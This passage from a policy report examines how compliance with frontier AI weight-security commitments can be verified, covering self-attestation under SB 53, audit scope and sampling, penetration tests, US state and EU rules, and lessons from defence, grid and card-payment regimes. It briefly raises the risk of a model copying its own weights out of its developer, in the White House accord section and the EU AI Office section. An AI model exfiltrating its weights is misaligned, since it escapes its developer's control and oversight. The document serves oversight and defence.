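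Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This reliance makes a developer's specific claims more valuable, even when the public can't test them. An engineer who discovers the flaw in the approval software can point to the claim it contradicts, but if the company had promised only "state-of-the-art" security, the engineer would first have to persuade an investigator that the flaw put the company's security below that standard.

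### The case for self-attestation

Self-attestation is cheap because the developer already knows its systems and doesn't have to pay outsiders to learn them. The law can also start working before regulators have a large technical staff. The extra paperwork may be modest too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The Brookings analysis of the law describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for future regulation.

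Keeping verification inside the company also limits how many people know its defences in detail. An outside examiner who learns where the weights are and how staff reach them becomes another target for foreign intelligence services. A public framework needn't create the same danger. A thief who read OpenAI's 24 claims would learn that it encrypts its weights and monitors access, but a competent thief would already assume this.

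The strongest argument against prescribing specific controls is that security practice changes faster than law. Anthropic wants flexible, lightweight standards that can adapt as developers agree on better practices, and warns against locking in technical approaches that may stop making sense. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules a possible strength for much the same reason. A law that listed every required control could leave developers maintaining outdated ones after attackers had changed their methods. Under SB 53, a developer can adopt a better control at once and update its framework.

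This is a good reason for legislators to let developers choose their own controls, but a weaker reason for developers to make vague promises. A company could promise that no single person or program can copy its weights, and still be free to change the software, hardware and procedures it uses to prevent this. An investigator could then test whether the promise holds. Gallagher argues that even an independent auditor would probably find that Anthropic meets its own compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. That is a critic's reading of one document, but any audit of a developer against its own framework is limited by how much the developer chose to promise.

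## Auditing weight security independently

An independent auditor can examine access logs, lists of stored copies and approval software that the public never sees. But an audit can be so narrow that it doesn't cover the weights at all, and its report may still sound reassuring. A checker therefore needs to know how the auditor did the work, starting with the standard the auditor applied.

### Choosing the standard

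Developers can offer three kinds of outside check, and a good result means something different for each.

| Outside check | What the examiner asks | What a good result proves about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of general information security (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | Does the company manage security in an orderly way and operate the controls it described? | Routine controls worked in the systems examined, which may not hold any weights |
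| Compliance review | Does the developer follow its own framework? | The developer kept its promises about weights, however modest they were |
| Test against a named attacker | Could an attacker with specified skills, resources and access copy the weights? | These testers found no way to copy the weights within the limits of the test |

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. In a Type II report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The company describes the system and selects the controls meant to satisfy the AICPA's criteria. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that it assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and keeps reviewing both. Neither standard has a requirement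 specific to model weights, and a company could have its customer-facing product audited under either one while leaving out its training cluster.

These certificates still give some assurance that a company removes the accounts of people who leave and installs security updates. Attackers often exploit lapses of this kind. A checker should ask for the scope, the list of failed tests in the SOC 2 report, and ISO 27001's "statement of applicability", which records the controls a company left out and why. Getting these may require a confidentiality agreement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that technology companies commonly advertise their certification but keep the reports confidential.

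Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A compliance review suits the American laws, but it only partly tests whether a developer meets Article 55, which requires adequate protection.

The reviewer's main difficulty is that many commitments are vague. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each one into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, "we restrict access to weights" could become three controls: two people approve every export, permissions expire after 30 days, and an alarm goes off when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. If the developer writes this list, it can choose controls it already knows it will pass. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors free to set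 their own criteria.

Reviewers can also grade how mature a process is, on a scale from "reactive" to "optimized". This works less well for weights, because a mature process can still fail to protect them. For example, a manager might complete an access review on time every quarter but approve everyone's access without checking it.

A poorly chosen standard is easy to spot in an audit report because the auditor will have measured the developer against "industry best practice" or "company policy" without specifying which attackers the controls should stop. If a commitment was too vague to assess, the auditor should say so, and a checker should treat that as a finding about the framework.

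### Fixing the scope

Next, the auditor needs a list of every place where weights are and everyone who can access them. The list should include unfinished versions of a model, backups, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. Contractors, data-centre technicians and the automated accounts that AI agents use may have access, as well as researchers.

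Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. A company may protect its public interface well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the storage behind it exposed. An auditor who tested only the interface would report good security, even though a thief who reached the storage would not need to go through the interface. Auditors can also concentrate on the best-known model and miss a riskier one, such as a custom model whose weights the developer has transferred to a customer's data centre.

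A developer that rents cloud servers may have no right to let its auditor inspect them, so the auditor relies on the host's own certificates. A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls under the "carve-out method", and a checker can search the report for that term. If the excluded supplier stores the weights, the audit leaves out much of the physical security that protects them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that the audit report list every exclusion with its reason, such as limited resources or a refusal of access. A checker can compare that list with the developer's registry of stored copies, if one exists. If the registry shows weights at six sites and the auditor covered four, the audit's conclusion applies only to those four. A scope described as "the production environment" is a warning sign, because it may leave out the clusters where the developer trains its next model.

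### Getting access

The evidence a developer provides determines what an auditor can establish. For example, a developer may promise that two people approve every copy of the weights. The written policy shows only that the rule exists. Approval records show that people used it, and interviews may reveal that engineers have a shortcut for urgent jobs. To find copies that nobody approved, the auditor has to compare the approval records with the storage system's logs.

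Developers can reasonably object that such access makes the auditor a target. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach banking data Capital One stored there.

An auditor of weight security doesn't need a copy of the weights, so nobody can steal the weights from the auditor, which would be the worst outcome. The auditor does need to know about the defences, but the developer can control how that information leaves the company. It can have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, record every file they open, and divide the work so that no auditor sees the whole system. With these precautions, a few vetted auditors probably add little to the risk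 from the many employees and suppliers who already know parts of the system. An audit firm that kept several developers' network plans on its own computers would add much more risk.

Developers can also use such precautions as an excuse to limit audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Illinois's new law gives auditors access to all necessary materials but also requires them to follow the developer's security protocols. These two rules would conflict if a developer wrote protocols that kept auditors away from its most sensitive cluster.

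Even when auditors have good access, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or think that speaking up won't change anything. Private interviews help, as does a clear explanation of what staff may disclose despite their confidentiality agreements.

Readers can spot poor access from how an audit report describes its evidence. An auditor who writes "We matched 212 exports in the storage log with 212 approvals" has checked the records, while one who writes "Management informed us that all exports require approval" is relying on management's word. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should do as financial auditors do and draw an adverse conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

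### Testing the controls

Auditors often test a sample because checking everything would take too long. Suppose a developer has 500 privileged accounts, which can change the systems or permissions that protect its weights, and 10 of them have rights they should not have. If the auditor picks *n* accounts at random, the probability of missing all 10 is the number of ways to choose *n* accounts from the other 490, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 500. The auditor has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the 10 with a sample of 60, and about a 97% chance with a sample of 150.

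The chances fall quickly when there are fewer bad accounts to find.

| Accounts with excess rights | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 | Chance with a sample of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 30% |

A sample that finds no accounts with excess rights gives only limited reassurance, because an attacker may need just one. Even if 22 accounts had excess rights, a sample of 60 would miss them all more than 5% of the time.

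The auditor doesn't need to sample permissions, because software can compare all 500 accounts with the list of approved rights. Sampling makes more sense for checks that require judgment, such as whether engineers' stated reasons for copying weights were genuine. In both cases, the auditor should take the list of accounts directly from the system that controls access. If the developer supplies the list and leaves out a forgotten administrator account, no sample from that list will find it.

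A useful audit report gives the total number of accounts, the sample size, the selection method and every failure. Without these details, a statement such as "We tested a selection of accounts and noted no exceptions" could describe five accounts that the developer picked.

Neither the sample of 60 nor the sample of 150 shows whether a skilled attacker could get in. Even if all 500 accounts had the right permissions, an attacker could take over the laptop of an engineer who is allowed to read the weights, or use an unknown flaw in the storage software that no permissions review would reveal.

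### Attempting a break-in

The developer can learn more by authorising testers to attack its systems. A sensible target is a dummy file as large as the real weights, stored in the same place under the same controls. The testers try to move this file out, so no real weights leave if they succeed. The security staff on duty shouldn't know about the test in advance, because it is partly meant to check whether they notice.

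The rules of the test should depend on which attacker the testers are imitating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as organised criminals, so a test at that level should include an attempt that starts from an ordinary employee's account. A test that only allows attacks from the internet can't show that the weights are secure against insiders.

If testers reach the weights, they have proved that a route exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the weights are secure. The testers may have had two weeks where a state intelligence service would have two years, and they can't bribe anyone. To judge security against such attackers, an auditor has to assume that one defence has already failed and work out what the attacker could do next. For example, the developer could give the testers a system administrator's credentials, as if that person had accepted a bribe, and see whether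 those credentials alone are enough to get the weights out.

Few firms are well qualified to do all of this. Homewood and colleagues rate security audit firms highly for handling sensitive information but find that they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have no experience of compliance reviews, so Homewood and colleagues suggest using a combination of firms. The shortage is probably less serious for weight security than for other parts of AI safety, because much of the work is protecting a large secret file in a data centre. Brundage and colleagues note that information security already has a more established group of penetration testers. The shortage is worst at the top of RAND's scale, because most people who can imitate a leading state cyber service presumably work, or have worked, for one.

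An auditor should read the restrictions on a security test before its result. Some testers are barred from deceiving employees, entering buildings or touching live systems, and are then reported to have "not gained access". The report should also record how long the testers worked, how far they got and when the first alarm went off. If they came within one step of the weights file and nobody noticed for nine days, the developer has a serious problem even though the testers never reached the file.

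### Reporting and follow-up

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the auditor's reasoning. They would give the full text to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to others. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft, but its objections should stay on record so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

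Developers can often fix problems before the auditor publishes, which is good for security but can mislead someone checking compliance. Suppose an auditor finds in March that an engineer acting alone could export weights, the developer corrects this in April, and the June report describes a working two-person rule. The developer failed to follow its framework in March, and under California's law that failure still counts. The report should therefore include problems the developer has already fixed, with dates.

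Every finding needs an owner, a deadline and a retest. The weakest follow-up is a note that "management has addressed this issue", which means the auditor took the developer's word for it. A checker can see whether the same finding appears in the next year's report. Homewood and colleagues also consider delaying certain development or deployment decisions until the company complies in key areas. For weights, a developer could agree not to copy a new model to any more hosts while a serious finding remains open.

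An audit also becomes outdated. If the developer moves its weights to a new cloud host a month after the audit, the report no longer describes the system in use. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions on which each conclusion depends and withdraw or downgrade it when those conditions change. They suggest a thorough security review once or twice a year, with extra reviews after incidents and new releases.

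### What the laws require

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires these audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer itself hires the auditor (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

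The audit covers weight security because the framework must cover it. But the auditor assesses "substantial compliance", which leaves room for judgment. If a developer promised to encrypt every copy of its weights and the auditor found one unencrypted backup among thousands, the auditor might still find substantial compliance. The Illinois audit is also essentially a compliance review, so it need not include an attempt to break in. But if a framework promises regular penetration tests, the auditor can check that they took place and ask to see the results.

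California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and these must take cybersecurity lapses into account. This partly addresses the worry that auditors could become targets, because a verifier that handles secrets carelessly could lose its designation.

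SB 813 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. These presumably include the controls for weights that large developers promise in their SB 53 frameworks. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings on each developer. A developer may want an audit anyway, because a court hearing a lawsuit against it over harm from an AI system can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

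The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version that banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure and let the state receive reports of misconduct. These provisions still need to be checked against the signed act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so by signing the accord it accepted outside assessment in principle. Business Standard's *US AI accord*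 notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

The accord's wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, does not mention model weights. Each company promises to ensure that "its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Under this clause, an auditor could examine whether a model could copy its own weights out of the company. The clause doesn't cover theft by a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee, so a company could keep its promise without having an auditor check for either.

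The EU Code gives developers more discretion than Illinois does. Signatories may replace the red-teaming it lists with equivalent measures, so they don't have to use one particular form of outside security review. A signatory that relies on such a review should describe it in its Model Report.

| Instrument | Who picks and pays the auditor | What becomes public | Is weight security in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
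| EU Code | The signatory, for any outside review it commissions | Summaries, where necessary; the AI Office receives the Model Report | Yes, measured against the Security Goal |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Yes, as far as the framework covers it |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The law requires no publication of results for each developer | Probably, through SB 53 |
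| California AB 1405 | The act regulates auditors and leaves hiring to others | A registry of auditors | Depends on the audit |
| White House accord | The company, presumably at its own expense | No stated duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | Not mentioned, though model behaviour may bring in part of it |

All of these instruments leave the choice of auditor to the developer, which raises the objection that paid auditors will be lenient. California's ban on tying an auditor's payment to the result removes only the crudest incentive. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small audit firm may depend on one such client for much of its income. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because their reputation is at stake, but outsiders can judge that reputation only if they can see some of the work.

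Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, and that audit firms avoid depending on one client for income or selling it consulting services. Other professions consider it worrying when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audit firms may find it hard to limit their dependence on one client when there are so few frontier developers. They would prefer a system in which the audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly, and they call for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

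According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verifiers. The government could then exclude incompetent firms, but developers would still hire their own verifiers and could choose the most lenient licensed firm. At present, the best protection for someone checking compliance is a report detailed enough to expose a lenient audit, including sample sizes, exclusions and the restrictions on any intrusion test.

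### How much assurance to ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents |
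| AAL-2 | Several months or longer | $1 million or more | Basic security failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, with authority to examine any system |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

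AAL-1 is too low for weight security. At that level, auditors mostly test a model through its programming interface and accept much of what the company tells them, so they would learn very little about where the company keeps its weights. An AAL-2 audit could show whether the promised controls exist and work. The cost seems unlikely to be prohibitive for the companies Illinois will require to be audited, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a developer subject to the requirement.

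The assurance levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how secure the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer can stop only unambitious attackers. A checker therefore needs to learn from the auditor both which of RAND's security levels the developer reaches and how thoroughly the auditor confirmed it.

Homewood and colleagues offer developers three packages for compliance reviews. In the minimalist one, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces only that a review took place. The more ambitious package adds a firm that evaluates AI models, interviews with staff, internal process documents and a short list of controls, and the developer publishes the overall result. Only the comprehensive package includes technical evidence such as system logs and tests of live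 infrastructure. Without that evidence, an auditor could easily miss an administrator who uses two accounts to approve their own copying of the weights.

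## What other security regimes show about self-attestation and audit

Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so the best evidence on what outside checks add comes from older industries. American defence contractors are the closest comparison because they hold technical files that foreign governments want to steal, and for years they attested to their own security.

Since 2016 the US Defense Department has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information to meet the 110 security requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard. Each contractor scores itself and enters the result in a government database. The score starts at 110 and drops by up to five points for each unmet requirement, so a company with very weak security can score below minus 200.

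### What government assessors found

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general picked 26 of 12,075 larger contractors to check whether they protected this information. The inspector general dropped 17 of them, for reasons such as an expired contract, and assessed the other nine. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The nine contractors were not a random sample, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem was.

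The Defense Contract Management Agency's assessment centre has examined many more contractors. It began in 2019 and had completed about 300 assessments when John Ellis, a division director at the agency, described the results at a conference. Only 25% of the companies met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. Yet most of the roughly 20,000 companies in the database had given themselves very high scores. Ellis worried that these scores gave the government a false sense of security.

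A company that missed one requirement counts as a failure just like one that missed 80, so the 25% figure doesn't show that three-quarters of contractors were insecure or dishonest. Ellis extended the result to the whole industry, which would be sound only if the 300 companies were typical. He also compared their results with overall scores in the database, but measuring overclaiming properly would require comparing each company's own score with the assessors' score for the same company.

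The most common failures are more useful to someone checking an AI developer. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists validated encryption as the requirement that contractors failed most often, followed by multi-factor authentication. Nick DelRosso of DIBCAC still named these two as the hardest in May 2026 (Federal News Network, 2026). The encryption rule requires products validated by a government programme, so a contractor can encrypt everything and still fail because its software isn't validated or because nobody switched on the validated mode. OpenAI promises both encryption and multi-factor authentication in its framework, but an auditor shouldn't assume that such basic controls work as described.

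Ellis believed that the assessments themselves improved security. He cited a company whose score rose from around minus 200 to a positive two-digit number over a few years. This is a single example, and it comes from the agency that assessed the company.

### Certification and its suspension

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify contractors' claims, and simplified it in 2024. Under the revised scheme, private assessors would examine most companies that hold sensitive defence information, once every three years and at the companies' expense. Government assessors would examine those with the most critical information. In each year between assessments, companies would affirm that they still complied.

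According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the Pentagon suspended the second and all later phases of this plan on 13 July 2026, before outside assessment became a general requirement.

| Phase | Planned start | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certification by private assessors | Suspended |
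| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment for the most critical information | Suspended |
| 4 | 2028 | All requirements in all applicable contracts | Suspended |

A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements, which were still paused when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had proposed short- and medium-term reforms. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks, much as it did before CMMC.

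Officials gave cost as the main reason. The Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm can spend about $593,800 per certification with a third-party assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman (2026). If those estimates are roughly right, most of the expense comes from meeting the requirements and documenting compliance, not from the outside assessor. Officials also cited a shortage of assessors, SecurityWeek reported. Only 92 firms were authorised to carry out assessments in December 2025, and GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for handling a shortfall.

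Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a scheme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

Because of the suspension, nobody can say what compulsory certification would have achieved. MeriTalk reports a survey in which 63% of contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Comparing this with the earlier 25% does not show that certification worked, because these companies had sought assessment before most contracts required it, while less prepared companies had good reason to wait. Of the companies assessed, 97% had also used outside help to prepare.

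Contractors' confidence in their own scores is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate. In a study by CyberSheath, a compliance company, self-assessed scores reached a record high while confidence in their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 80% of the organisations with the weakest scores believed their scores would withstand review (SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*). Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings because they sell products or services to contractors worried about compliance.

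Customers may continue to require some outside checks. The assessment firm Redspin found that only 10.6% of subcontractors had heard from their main contractor that it was pausing its own CMMC requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. A large customer of an AI developer could likewise insist on an audit that the law doesn't require.

### Penalties for false claims

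Contractors who misstate their security still risk a lawsuit during the pause, as Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* points out. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

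In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142, but it didn't correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former cybersecurity manager's allegation that it had misrepresented its compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts.

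The MORSECORP case shows the limits of both self-attestation and private review. The consultant's score differed from the company's own by 246 points, but for almost a year afterward the government saw only the company's original score. An AI developer's auditor could find a similar discrepancy, so it matters whether the auditor must report to anyone outside the company.

Settlements don't show how many contractors make false claims, because they cover only contractors that someone caught and the government chose to pursue. DoD OIG reported that it had supported five investigations since 2022, while the database contains 20,000 companies. Settlement amounts also depend on the contracts involved and on negotiation, so they don't measure how bad the security was.

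### Audits of the power grid

American electricity companies have had regulator-backed audits for much longer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory cybersecurity rules for the grid, which a federal regulator must approve. At least every three years, regional bodies under NERC audit the companies that operate the grid. Between audits, companies certify their own compliance and report their own violations, partly because self-reporting can reduce the penalty.

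The early rules let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and a company with none was exempt from most of the requirements. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31% of companies in a survey had identified even one critical asset, and only 29% of those that owned or operated power plants. Some of the rest were small and may have been right that they had none. But Assante was concerned that others had assumed their assets weren't critical unless someone proved otherwise.

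NERC later replaced much of this discretion with fixed thresholds. Since 2016, for example, computer systems that could quickly disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more at one power plant have fallen into a stricter category, regardless of their owner's assessment. Auditors can check a threshold like this far more easily than they can dispute a company's judgment.

Outside enforcement has exposed large failures. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations, 13 of which it rated as serious. But the number of violations doesn't measure whether the grid became safer, because it also rises when auditors look harder or companies report more honestly. Since 2020 regulators have kept notices of cybersecurity violations confidential to avoid helping attackers, so the public can't check whether the auditors are strict.

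### Privately paid assessors in the card industry

Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. The largest businesses usually hire an approved assessor to examine them every year, while smaller ones mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire. As under the AI audit laws, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

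Some companies had millions of card numbers stolen soon after passing their security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments, passed its assessment in April 2008. Prosecutors later said that hackers had broken into its corporate network the previous December. The hackers eventually stole about 130 million card numbers. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen 40 million card numbers from it.

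After the Heartland theft, Visa said that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than assessors search an unbreached one. In a large network, they will usually find some lapse. A fair test would examine unbreached companies just as closely.

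Verizon, which sells these assessments, has published figures on whether compliance lasts. Of the organisations it checked between their yearly validations, 55.4% were fully compliant in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Verizon's customers may not be typical, and the figures can't isolate the effect of hiring an assessor. Large companies had outside assessments from the standard's early years, so there is no good period of pure self-attestation for comparison.

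### What carries over to AI developers

The 25% figure for defence contractors shouldn't be applied to AI companies, because about three-quarters of those contractors are small businesses, and many struggled to afford the controls. OpenAI and Google have far more money and expertise. But Aerojet Rocketdyne, Heartland and Target were also large companies, so a developer's size is no reason to accept its self-attestation.

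The practical objections that stopped CMMC are much weaker for AI. The Pentagon's centre assessed about 300 contractors in a few years, and the EU's list of signatories has only 21 companies, so a public body with suitable staff could examine every frontier developer regularly. A bill of $593,800 might ruin a five-person firm, but not a developer large enough to fall under the American state laws.

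The grid's problem with scope also applies to model weights, since a developer that decides for itself which copies to protect could leave some out. A fixed rule would help, such as one covering every stored copy from which someone could run the model. The card industry's problem with timing applies too, because developers can move their weights between audits.

None of these regimes offers good evidence about stopping state attackers. The 110 requirements are only the Pentagon's middle level. For its most critical unclassified information, the Pentagon planned to add 24 requirements aimed at skilled, persistent attackers and to use government assessors instead of private ones, but it suspended that phase before it began. xAI relies on NIST SP 800-171, and the Pentagon's design suggests that xAI would need more than that standard to stop the state-sponsored attackers in its Security Goal.

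The card industry also finds out when its security fails, because thieves use the stolen card numbers, customers complain, and banks trace the fraud back to the company that lost the numbers. A theft of model weights may leave no such trail, so regulators can't rely on thefts to show which audits were too lenient, and will need to repeat some of the auditors' tests themselves.

The hardest difference to overcome is that there is no agreed, detailed list of controls for model weights. Without one, an auditor can't produce anything like MORSECORP's score of minus 142, which prosecutors could compare with the company's claim. Such a list would also be hard to keep current. NIST issued a new revision of its standard in May 2024, and almost two years later CMMC still used the old one. The bodies that train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials once new rules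 were final. A standard for weights would have to change faster, or specify only the results that developers must achieve.

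## How the EU AI Office investigates security

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had formal powers to check how developers protect their models. It can demand documents, test models and request changes. Its parent body, the European Commission, can fine developers. The Office first used these powers in late August, when it asked roughly ten developers how they stop people and AI systems from stealing their models. By early December, it had apparently only asked questions.

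### From a conversation to a fine

| Step | AI Act | What the Office or the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Article 91(2) | Discuss concerns with the developer before making a formal demand | None; the step is optional |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else necessary to assess compliance | The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
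| Evaluation | Article 92 | Examine the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so | The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| Measures | Article 93 | Request mitigations, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For mitigations, an evaluation must have raised serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Fine | Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have a chance to respond to preliminary findings |

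The Office can skip some of these steps. For example, the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request without first testing its model. But according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only where the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". A developer that had answered every question could argue that the Office already knew enough. The Office could reply that it can't judge security from unverified statements. The Office's argument seems stronger, but the powers are too new for the courts to have settled the point. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even if the information it has is sufficient.

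As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the developer's EU representative. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. To make a developer fix its weight security, the Commission would presumably have to evaluate the model first and then request mitigations. This reading still needs to be checked against the European Commission's *Article 93*, an online edition that marks changes made in 2026.

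A developer may also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding. A binding commitment could be more useful than a promise in a framework, because breaking it would let the Commission reopen the case. For example, a developer that committed to having two people approve every export of weights couldn't quietly drop that rule from its next framework.

Taking a model off the European market would put commercial pressure on the developer but would not itself change how the weights are stored or protected. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure, allows the European Commission to block a model temporarily even before it opens proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

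Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can impose the fine up to five years after the infringement ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the regulation, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A developer that deletes its access logs after twelve months may therefore lose evidence it needs to defend itself.

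### Access to systems and buildings

An evaluation could involve more access than most private audits. The regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, or more, and the developer must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. But the access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and the Commission must specify in advance which components it wants.

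Access to the hosting infrastructure is probably the most valuable kind of access for checking weight security. Experts with an ordinary employee's account could try to copy a dummy file, or compare the permissions on the storage system with the developer's list of approved staff. It's less clear whether they could examine every place that holds weights. The servers that run a model for customers certainly host it, but a developer could argue that an old backup does not. The list of kinds of access isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could name the backup in its decision if it knew the backup existed. Demanding a full inventory of copies under Article 91 first would help.

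The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This stops the developer from learning which dangerous abilities the Office is testing for. But the same logs could show that someone had taken over an evaluator's account and was copying the weights. The developer could reasonably ask to stop recording the evaluators' prompts but keep the alarms on its storage system.

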